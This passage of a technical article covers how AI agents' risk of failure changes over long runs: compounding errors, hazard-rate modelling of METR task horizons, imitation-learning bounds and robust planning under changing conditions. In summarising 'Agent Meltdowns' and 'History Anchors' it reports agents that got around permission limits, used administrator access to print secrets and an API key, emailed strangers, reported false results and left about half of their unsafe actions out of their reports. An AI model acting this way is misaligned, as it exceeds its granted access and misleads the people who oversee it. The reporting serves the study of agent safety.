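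The effect is harder to measure in tasks with many possible actions. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed commands, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, because difficult tasks produce more failed commands as well as fewer successes.

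To isolate the effect of the history, the researchers stopped runs partway through and continued them from the same state with the same number of actions left. They added one to three failed commands that had changed nothing in the simulated house to some copies, and neutral text of the same length to others. Three failed commands lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 to 5.9 for three neutral insertions. Across all the comparisons, failed commands lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

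This is good evidence that errors in the context cause worse decisions, but the amplification is much smaller than the raw gap of 33 points. It may be larger for struggling agents, many of which accumulate more than the three failures inserted here.

One remedy is to remove the errors from the context. In the running-total task, accuracy improved when the model was given only its most recent turns, because the latest total contains everything it needs. But removing the office agent's earlier turns might also remove the information that the text it is holding is confidential. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests a more selective approach. It found that when small models repeat a call that has just failed, the wording of the failed call causes the repetition, not the error message. A developer could try deleting the call and keeping the message, which explains what went wrong.

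### When the history contains unsafe actions

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether a record of harmful behaviour leads to more of it. In each of 100 scenarios, the model read that it had already taken three unsafe actions, such as buying a leaked exam, and then chose between two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral prompt, six of the 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe option, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time.

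All the histories in this test were unsafe, so we can't tell how much of the 76% was due to the history. The figure also fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order. A further test is more informative about the cause because it varied the number of unsafe actions in the history, using a prompt that favoured continuing as before. When the history contained no unsafe actions, every model chose unsafely at most 8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% to 100% after a single unsafe action. GPT-5.5 was still at or below 3% after one unsafe action but rose to 76% after two.

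For models like these, the state should include how many unsafe actions the agent has taken, and perhaps its instructions about consistency. A label such as "has acted unsafely before" would not distinguish one unsafe action from two, so for GPT-5.5 under that prompt it would combine a 3% risk with a 76% risk.

### Unsafe workarounds after ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to ordinary obstacles, such as a missing file or web page or a refusal of permission. They tested five agent programs with nine language models and simulated seven kinds of error, without trying to trick or attack the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something the researchers classed as unsafe at medium or high severity, such as changing access permissions, searching through unrelated files, contacting strangers or reporting false results.

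In one run, an agent did not have permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found a log of administrator commands and discovered that it could act as an administrator. It then printed all the system's settings, which included the secret from the file and the researchers' OpenAI access key.

The researchers also applied their grading to 406 successful runs of the same tasks without simulated errors. They found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate of harmful steps was 0.41 per 1,000 in these runs and 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with errors, about 160 times as high. Since these are rates per step, the greater length of the runs with errors can't explain the difference. But the error-free group included only successful runs, so it left out any that failed without a simulated error. The ratio may therefore be too high, although it would have to be far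 too high to change the conclusion.

These results are strong evidence that some states make agents act more riskily. They are weaker evidence that agents' own actions lead them into those states, because the researchers put them there. The 64.9% also covers only runs that met an error. If 5% of an operator's runs met one of these errors, the same behaviour would produce meltdowns in about 3% of all runs.

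The individual runs do show agents making their own situation worse. Affected runs contained an average of two unsafe behaviours. In one run, a website kept rejecting an agent's requests for a dataset because the agent had sent too many. The agent tried to get around the limit and came across the site owner's CV, which contained an email address. It then sent the owner an unsolicited message and continued searching for the file elsewhere until its time ran out. The agent could send the email only because it had found the address while trying to get around the limit.

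Jha and colleagues found no fewer meltdowns when they increased GPT-5's reasoning effort, and some behaviours, such as getting around access restrictions, became more common in more capable OpenAI models. Reasoning may stop a model from repeating earlier mistakes in a calculation, but it also helps an agent find ways around restrictions.

Agents disclosed only about half of their unsafe behaviours in their final reports to users. An operator who estimated transition probabilities from those reports instead of complete logs could underestimate them by about half.

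### Compounding error in imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied a similar problem long before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. If it makes a mistake, it may enter a state the expert never visited, where it has no recorded decision to copy and its next action is more likely to be wrong.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting limit on the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total cost J(π) then satisfies

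J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J(π\*) is the expert's cost. The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and the mistake can affect up to T steps.

For example, suppose a car learns from a driver who never leaves the road. On the road it makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps, and each mistake takes it off the road, where it stays because it has never seen how to get back. On average, it spends 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the time off the road, even though the chance of leaving is the same at every step on the road.

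If the car instead had a 20% chance per step of returning to the road, the expected costs would be 0.48 and 0.98, so doubling the horizon would only roughly double the cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) generalise this result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner has an error rate of ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows in proportion to the horizon. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then T²ε, which grows with the square of the horizon.

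The DAgger method trains the learner for the states it actually reaches. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state, and the learner trains on these answers together with the old data. This training can remove amplification, but it requires an expert who can give the right answer in states that only an unskilled learner would enter. The learner must also enter those states, which is dangerous if some of them are fatal.

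Later work shows that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without such corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse plain copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner heavily for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. They assume that the expert's policy is deterministic, that it is one of a finite set Π of candidates, and that the learner uses the same policy at every step rather than learning a separate one for each. With n recorded runs of H steps and a reward of up to 1 per step, the learner's shortfall is then at most of the order

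H × log |Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. If the total reward has a fixed range, H disappears from the formula altogether. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, measured on such a fixed scale, did not grow with the horizon.

This is consistent with the earlier limit. A learner with the error rate Ross and Bagnell assume can still do as badly as they say, but Foster and colleagues show that, with a given number of demonstrations, better training can find a policy that stays close to the expert over whole runs.

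In other cases, the shortfall can still grow with H². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves this for a setting that allows a separate policy for every step, so what the learner finds out at one step need not help at the next. The result holds even if the learner can question the expert during training. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the growth falls to H^1.5. Foster and colleagues also find that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when the expert acts randomly and rewards come at every step, though a condition similar to a small u removes it.

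Another exception may matter more for language models, which learn to imitate text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The favourable result assumes that some candidate matches the expert exactly, but no model is likely to match human writers exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without an exact match, errors can grow with length again. Better methods could avoid this in principle, but computationally efficient ones can improve only up to a limit. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) notes that standard training can even amplify the mismatch when the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Current agents also receive reinforcement learning, which trains them on their own actions, so these theorems describe only part of how they learn.

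### Recovery

Recovery is the opposite of amplification, and an agent can do both. With the office agent's 20% share of risky actions in Strained, its mean time to failure depends strongly on its chance of returning to Normal:

| Chance of returning to Normal per step | Stays in Strained that end in a leak | Mean steps to failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 43 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 110 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 177 |

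Doubling the chance of recovery helps about as much as halving the share of risky actions in Strained, which would give 187 steps. A developer who can't make an agent careful under strain may still be able to help it recover sooner.

Real agents often recover from their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs in *When to Intervene?*. The agents corrected 725 of their 1,403 errors without help. Recovery typically took two steps in desktop tasks and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

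Experience within a run may also help. After recovering from one error, an agent recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. This seems to be the reverse of self-conditioning, perhaps because the context now contains a correction as well as a mistake. But an agent that has fixed one error of a certain type has already shown that it can fix that type, so some of the difference would exist even if it had learned nothing.

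Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was therefore about as bad as recovering from none, although agents probably also recover from more errors on easier tasks.

Duan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor should let an agent continue when it will probably correct itself. Their method for predicting this identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the model. Whether waiting makes sense also depends on what can happen in the meantime. Two extra steps do little harm if an agent has typed a city into the wrong box, but they carry a 17% risk of a leak if the office agent is in the Strained state.

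## Checking whether the hazard really stays constant

Engineers can use a short trial to predict the risk of a long deployment only if they know how the hazard changes during a run. Researchers have argued about how it changes for AI agents on long tasks. They are studying failed tasks rather than leaks or accidents, but the statistical problem is the same as for an unsafe state.

### Half-lives and falling hazards

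The data come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks. METR measures each task's length by the time skilled people take to complete it, then estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length is called the agent's 50% time horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of the time a human would take to do the task. The agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The longest task an agent can complete with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) half-lives, so its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon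 of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible model from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

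S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale and k, the shape, determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), falls (k below 1) or rises (k above 1). With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their hazards did not fall any faster. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

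For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two models give very different results:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR fits a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Hamilton found that this curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull for seven others. But Ord points out that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also found that a penalty term in its fitting procedure had generally lowered the 80% horizons. An operator who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a trustworthy horizon from these data.

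### Why a pooled curve can't settle the question

This kind of curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than tracking when the agent fails within a single task. A falling hazard may therefore come from differences between the tasks.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 1% at every step and the other half 10%. The pooled hazard starts at 5.5%, but the runs on hard tasks soon fail, and most of the surviving runs are on easy ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if the hazard of every task instead rises steadily and doubles by step 50:

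| Step | Easy tasks among surviving runs (constant hazards) | Pooled hazard, each task constant | Pooled hazard, each task rising |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 86% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 98% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 99% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

With constant hazards, the pooled figure falls by four fifths although no task becomes safer. With rising hazards, it still falls for about 40 steps, so someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that long runs become safer when each one is becoming more dangerous. Survival analysts call unobserved differences in hazard frailty, because in a human population the frail tend to die first.

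Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and there is good reason to take it seriously. METR (2026) reports in a note on the limits of time horizons that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the software and research tasks it originally measured. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty within METR's own 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent would appear to have a very low hazard across that range because the longer tasks are not much harder.

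### What the curve can identify

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly which hazards are compatible with a given curve. In Zhao's model, the agent completes task i, of length t, with probability

exp(−Zᵢ (t/s)ᵏ).

Zᵢ is the frailty, here the difficulty of the task, and k is the shape of the hazard within each task. Difficulty varies between tasks, but its distribution must be the same at every task length.

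If β is at most 1, a log-logistic curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Let the hazard rate λ differ between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is then

∫ h e^(−λh) e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

which is METR's curve. Each task has its own half-life, but the pooled curve has a falling hazard.

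More generally, a log-logistic curve is compatible with a within-task shape k if and only if k is at least β. The same holds for a fitted Weibull curve, so Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 shows only that the true within-task shape is at least 0.6, which allows a falling, constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would not remove the ambiguity.

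### How repeated runs help

Running the same task twice provides the missing information, because both runs face the same difficulty. If a task has a constant hazard, two runs both survive 20 steps as often as one run survives 40, because each case requires 40 steps without a failure. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example with hazards of 1% and 10%, both probabilities are 34%.

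If the hazard rises during a run, one run is less likely to survive 40 steps than two runs are to both survive 20 steps each. If the hazard falls, the 40-step run is more likely to survive. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. For two 30-minute tasks, the matching single run takes 60 minutes if k = 1, 42 minutes if k = 2 and 95 minutes if k = 0.6. Researchers can read this length off the success curves for one run and for two runs, then solve for k.

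The runs must be independent once the task is fixed. If an outage makes both runs fail, their outcomes match for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the method overestimates k. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches.

### The first steps of a longer task

Repeated runs measure the hazard within a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't confirm it because each task has only one length.

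Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, the first half of a 48-step task is as risky as a 24-step task. Then 20% of the long runs fail in the first half and 37.5% of the remainder fail in the second, so the hazard rises. But perhaps the longer task is harder from the start, and 35% of runs fail in the first half. Then about 23% of the remainder fail in the second half, so the hazard falls. Both cases produce the same completion rates, so we can't tell from those rates alone whether the hazard rises or falls.

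Zhao proves that if a model that satisfies the prefix assumption fits the end-of-task results, no statistical method can detect from those results alone that the assumption is false. End-of-task results can refute the assumption only in special cases, such as when agents succeed more often on longer tasks. Otherwise, testing it requires scoring the same early steps in tasks of different lengths.

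### Four experiments on the same early steps

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments, each with an analysis plan written in advance but not registered externally. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplied the current value by a number from one list and added a number from the other. A 24-step problem was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the length of the task.

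Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs per problem at each length. The table shows how much less often the model got all the shared steps right in the longer version:

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
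| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the short version, compared with 573 in the long one. With Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, most of the extra failures came near the end of the steps that the two versions share. Among runs with no earlier error, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

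The decomposition experiment separated the effect of longer lists from the effect of asking for more answers. Longer lists lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, even though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for all 48 values instead of 24 lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the drops were 16.9 and 11.4 points. Part of the 11.4-point drop may come from long runs that produced no readable answer, but excluding unreadable runs still left a drop of 8.2 points.

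The hazard also rose within the long runs. Zhao checked this by comparing how often one run got all 48 steps right with how often two runs of the same problem both got the first 24 right. In the pilot, single runs succeeded 49.5 percentage points less often than pairs, and the difference had the same direction in all four experiments. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption, because all the runs have the same length. The hazard therefore accumulated faster in the second half for at least some problems, though not necessarily for most.

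When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its failure rate returned to about the level of a short task. An operator could try dividing long work into new tasks in the same way, but someone would have to verify each intermediate result.

Zhao cites other work with similar results. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models become less accurate on each of several independent subtasks when given them together, and suggest that the models implicitly ration their reasoning. Jingxuan Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the number of items in a prompt matters more than the prompt's length. In Zhao's test with independent sums, accuracy on the first 24 fell by 3.6 points when the list doubled, so the effect can occur even when no step uses the previous result.

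The experiments tested two fairly small models on one artificial task, without tools. They show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but not how often it fails in software work.

### Another look at METR's data

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's data, which cover 20 and 33 AI models, with some overlap. None of the main analyses found a within-task hazard that clearly falls. The method may have missed one, but the result removes the support that Hamilton's fits seemed to give for a falling hazard.

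There was some evidence of rising hazards for the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the older release, the whole 95% interval for k was above 1 for all five of these models, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. GPT-5's estimate was about 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 8. In the newer release, the whole interval was above 1 for three of the five models with enough such pairs.

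The newer result depends on how METR obtained the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid timings for them. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely above 1.

All these estimates of k also rely on the prefix assumption. Without it, a k of 3.3 may only mean that difficulty grows much faster than human time. In the experiments, longer tasks made the early steps harder, which violates the assumption and inflates k. In one comparison, the estimated shape was 7.45 from the end-of-task results and 4.20 from the steps within the runs, although Zhao doesn't consider the size of this gap reliable.

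An anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2027, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it used repeated runs to estimate the distribution of difficulty and found shapes above 1 after correcting for it. This method too requires the assumption that difficulty doesn't change with length. If difficulty grows as a power of length, the method measures the sum of that power and the within-task shape, and the two can't be separated using the data.

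Differences in difficulty also affect the published horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and concluded that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

We therefore still do not know whether agents' hazards rise or fall during real tasks. In a safety estimate, it would be a mistake to infer from a flattening pooled curve that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs.

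### Testing an agent step by step

An engineer with complete logs can check this better than METR's end-of-task results allow, starting with a plot of the hazard at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots this for a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward, which counted as failure, in 14,025 of 84,540 runs.

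They also fitted a logistic model of the hazard,

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a known feature of the run, such as the AI model or the persona in the prompt. Each run contributes one row of data per step, marked 1 if it fails there and 0 otherwise. Since every step has its own αₜ, the hazard can rise, fall or do both, unlike in a Weibull model.

The pooled hazard was 6.2% at the first step and low afterwards, but the individual models followed three patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both early and late peaks. The fitted equation can't represent these differences, because the features shift the whole curve up or down without changing its pattern over time. It also has no frailty term to account for unrecorded differences between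 runs, which could still make the hazard appear to fall.

The engineer should then plot the hazard separately for each state. For the office agent, both plots would be flat, because the overall hazard rises only because the agent moves between Normal and Strained. If the hazard within Strained changed over time, either the transition table would be wrong or the state would leave out something that affects the hazard.

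A more complete check fits one chain to the early steps and another to the late ones, then compares the two row by row with a chi-squared test. This needs a lot of data. If the office agent leaked in 10 of 100 early steps in Strained and 20 of 100 late ones, the difference would only just be significant at the usual 5% level. With 15 late leaks, it would be far from significant. Splitting the logs by calendar date instead of by step tests whether the agent or its environment has changed between runs.

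Pooling different tasks can produce a significant difference between early and late steps even when each task's hazard is constant. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, for example, the pooled hazard is 3.7% over the first 25 steps and 1.3% over the next 25. The engineer can rule out this cause by comparing early and late steps using many runs of the same task.

For the order test, which checks whether one state of memory is enough, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calculates

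ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, k is the number of free parameters, and the subscripts refer to one and two states of memory. A negative value favours the longer memory. But a mixture of tasks can also produce a negative value, because a run that has stayed in Strained for two steps is more likely to be on a task that keeps it there. Dhodapkar and Pishori's model failed its order test after they had pooled four very different kinds of task, so the failure alone doesn't show that their agents' next steps depended on earlier ones. A chain whose probabilities drift slowly may also pass the test. If the order test or the timing check fails, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the logs into more uniform groups before counting transitions.

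To measure hidden differences between tasks directly, the engineer can run each task at least twice. The share of pairs in which both runs succeed, minus the square of the overall success rate, estimates the variance of the success probability across tasks. In the example with hazards of 1% and 10%, both runs survive 20 steps in 34% of pairs, while the square of the overall success rate is 22%. That gap of 12 percentage points would be zero if the tasks didn't differ. Spreading the runs over several days makes it less likely that a shared fault causes the gap. If runs are scored only at the end, the engineer still can't tell whether the hazard changes within a task unless the prefix assumption holds.

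That assumption needs a separate test that runs the same task at two lengths and compares the results at a checkpoint fixed in advance. For the office agent, engineers could compare the leak rate after ten steps of a ten-step assignment with the rate after the same ten steps of a 100-step assignment. They would need about 330 independent runs at each length for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the leak rate from 6.3%.

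When each task has several runs, Zhao's sign-flip test avoids treating them as separate evidence. It calculates the difference in early-step risk between the two lengths for each task, then randomly reverses the signs of these differences thousands of times. If length has no effect, positive and negative differences are equally likely, so the observed average should be typical of the averages produced by the random reversals. A significant result shows that the longer version changes the risk of the early steps. The test cannot distinguish the effect of the longer input from that of the larger request or some other difference between the prompts, and the size of the effect may differ at a third length.

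## Setting safety limits when the dynamics can change

Engineers set a risk limit using past data, but the limit applies to future runs. Suppose an agent's hazard was 0.001 per step when they measured it, and the agent will now run for 1,000 steps. The risk depends heavily on how the hazard changes from here:

| Hazard | Risk within 100 steps | Risk within 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halves every 200 steps | 8.1% | 24% |
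| Stays constant | 9.5% | 63% |
| Doubles every 200 steps | 11.3% | 99.99% |

It is hard to distinguish the doubling hazard from the constant one in a short trial. Even if the engineers knew the starting hazard exactly, they would need about 2,400 runs of 100 steps to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart.

An operator can also permit only shorter runs if the hazard might rise. With a hazard of 0.00001 per step, the risk reaches 1% after about 1,000 steps if the hazard stays constant, but after about 430 if it doubles every 200 steps. The tests in the previous section can reveal that a hazard has changed. To set a limit, the operator also has to assume how the hazard could change next, which depends on what is causing the change.

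### Three causes of change

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive change, which comes only from outside factors, from active change, which results from the agent's own past actions. Both can happen at once. The agent itself can also change, because a developer updates it or it keeps learning.

All three can affect the office agent. The company may replace its email filter, which is a passive change. A developer may retrain the agent, which changes the policy but not the environment. Colleagues may stop checking messages after seeing months of clean ones, which is an active change. Each of these alters the agent's Markov chain, so we cannot identify the cause from a rising leak rate alone.

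Engineers can separate the causes by keeping a frozen copy of the old agent and periodically running it on the same tasks. If its leak rate changes, something in the environment has changed. Comparing departments that use the agent a lot with similar ones that hardly use it can then help show whether the agent caused the change. Knowing the cause helps engineers choose a response, since stopping updates to the agent would not fix a failing filter.

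### Adding time or a hidden cause to the state

A non-stationary MDP has transition probabilities pₜ(s′ | s, a) that depend on the time t. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it is equivalent to a stationary MDP whose state includes the time. For example, "Strained in March" and "Strained in April" become different states, each with fixed transition probabilities. But if the engineers split a year of logs by month, they need about twelve times as many runs to estimate each row of transition probabilities as precisely as before.

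Collecting more data doesn't always help, because an agent can't choose which times to visit. If the clock counts steps since the start of a run, engineers can observe step 500 again by starting another run. But if the clock shows the calendar date, nobody has data on next month, so the enlarged model can describe past changes but can't predict future ones without a further assumption.

Changing dynamics can be modeled as the effect of a hidden cause. In a hidden-mode MDP, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson trace to Choi and colleagues (1999), the environment switches between several stationary MDPs and the agent can't see which one is active. Suppose an office's email filter breaks with probability 0.001 per step, and the company repairs a broken filter with probability 0.01 per step. These probabilities are constant, so a model that includes the filter's condition is stationary and can be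 used to predict future risk.

This model also needs more data. The filter is broken about 9% of the time, and the agent spends less than 10% of its time in Strained, so both are true in fewer than 1 step in 100. The row for that combination matters most for leaks. The model also covers only the kinds of fault the engineers included, so it can't predict the effect of a new one.

A single huge partially observable MDP could, in principle, include every possible change. Chandak and colleagues argue that this is generally not viable, because methods for learning from one long run assume that the agent can revisit every state. In their public health example, nobody can go back to an earlier decade and try different treatments.

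### Planning for the worst probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each row of transition probabilities with a set of possible rows, and its solution is the policy with the best worst case. Wang and Atia (2026) give an example in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. An agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads permanently to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The safe action has a 0.4 probability of reaching the state with reward 1. The risky action's probability of reaching it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the best single estimate is 0.5.

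An ordinary planner takes the risky action because its estimated average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the safe action. A robust planner compares the worst cases and takes the safe action, because its average reward is at least 0.4, while the risky action's could be as low as 0.1.

If every value from 0.1 to 0.9 were equally likely, the risky action would be better 62.5% of the time, and the robust planner would lose 0.1 on average by being cautious. Its decision depends only on the lower end of the range, so it would switch to the risky action if the engineers could show that this action succeeds at least 41% of the time.

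Wang and Atia's guarantee also holds when the transition probabilities change at every step, even in ways that depend on the full history, provided they stay within the uncertainty set. A policy with no memory is still optimal. But the set has to include future conditions, and a confidence interval from last year's logs accounts only for sampling error under last year's conditions.

Suppose the office agent's chance of moving from Normal to Strained may be as high as 4.3% and its chance of moving from Strained to Unsafe as high as 17.4%, the upper ends of the intervals calculated earlier. The worst-case risk over ten steps is then 13.2% instead of 6.3%, and the mean time to failure is 56 steps instead of 110.

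This calculation puts both probabilities at their worst values at once. If the sampling errors are independent, the chance that both true values exceed these limits is only about 0.06%. The usual robust model is pessimistic in the same way because it chooses the worst case separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Engineers could instead link the probabilities, but Wang and Atia note that the best long-run policy may then need memory or may not exist.

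Long-run guarantees are also sensitive to tiny probabilities. Any constant hazard above zero makes eventual failure certain, so widening a robust model's uncertainty set to include a hazard of one in a billion per step can raise the worst-case eventual risk from 0 to 1. An operator who uses such a model to set a limit should therefore choose a finite horizon.

### Limiting the speed of change

Allowing the probabilities to jump anywhere within a set at any time can be too pessimistic for a slow process such as wear. Lecarpentier and Rachelson instead limit the change per step. They require that

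W₁(pₜ, pₜ′) ≤ L × |t − t′|,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has moved and how far. The agent has a correct model of the current dynamics, called a snapshot, but doesn't know how they will develop. The range of possible dynamics therefore widens the further ahead it plans.

The same idea gives a simple limit on accumulated risk. If the hazard is h now and can rise by at most L per step, the hazards over the next H steps add up to at most about

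hH + LH²/2.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so even slow drift matters in a long run. With a hazard of 0.00001 per step, the first term is 1% over 1,000 steps. To be sure the second term stays below 1%, the engineers would have to know that the hazard rises by no more than 0.00000002 per step. Such a small rate would be hard to establish from logs, so frequent new measurements are usually a better safeguard than a long forecast.

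Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planning algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search, looks several steps ahead and assumes the worst permitted change at each step. They tested it on a grid with a goal at either end of a bridge and holes along the sides. Every move worked perfectly at first, but one or both halves of the bridge then became slippery. The goal on the right was closer, so a planner that used only the current dynamics always went right. The new algorithm went left because that route, though longer, was less dangerous in the worst case.

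The snapshot planner did well and the cautious route was a poor choice when only the left half became slippery, but the opposite was true when only the right half did. The cautious algorithm's results varied less, and it had the best average over the worst 5% of runs. On that measure it even beat a planner that knew exactly how the bridge would change, because that planner maximised the overall average.

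The method takes a lot of computation. With 10 states and 4 actions, a tree that looks six steps ahead can have about 4 billion end points. The method also fails if the assumed limit on how fast the dynamics can change is wrong, as it would be if a software update changed the environment overnight.

### When actions wear out the environment

A limit on how fast the dynamics can change doesn't help an agent choose actions that cause less damage. Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that does one task a day by walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers later rewards for both.

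Suppose each day of running lowers all later earnings by 1%. Running always earns 25% more than walking on the same day, so an agent that attributes the wear to outside causes will run every day. After 48 days it has earned less than one that always walked, and after 100 days its total is 634, compared with 800 for walking. The agent can make this mistake even if it keeps updating its model of the motors, because it is right each day that running will earn more that day.

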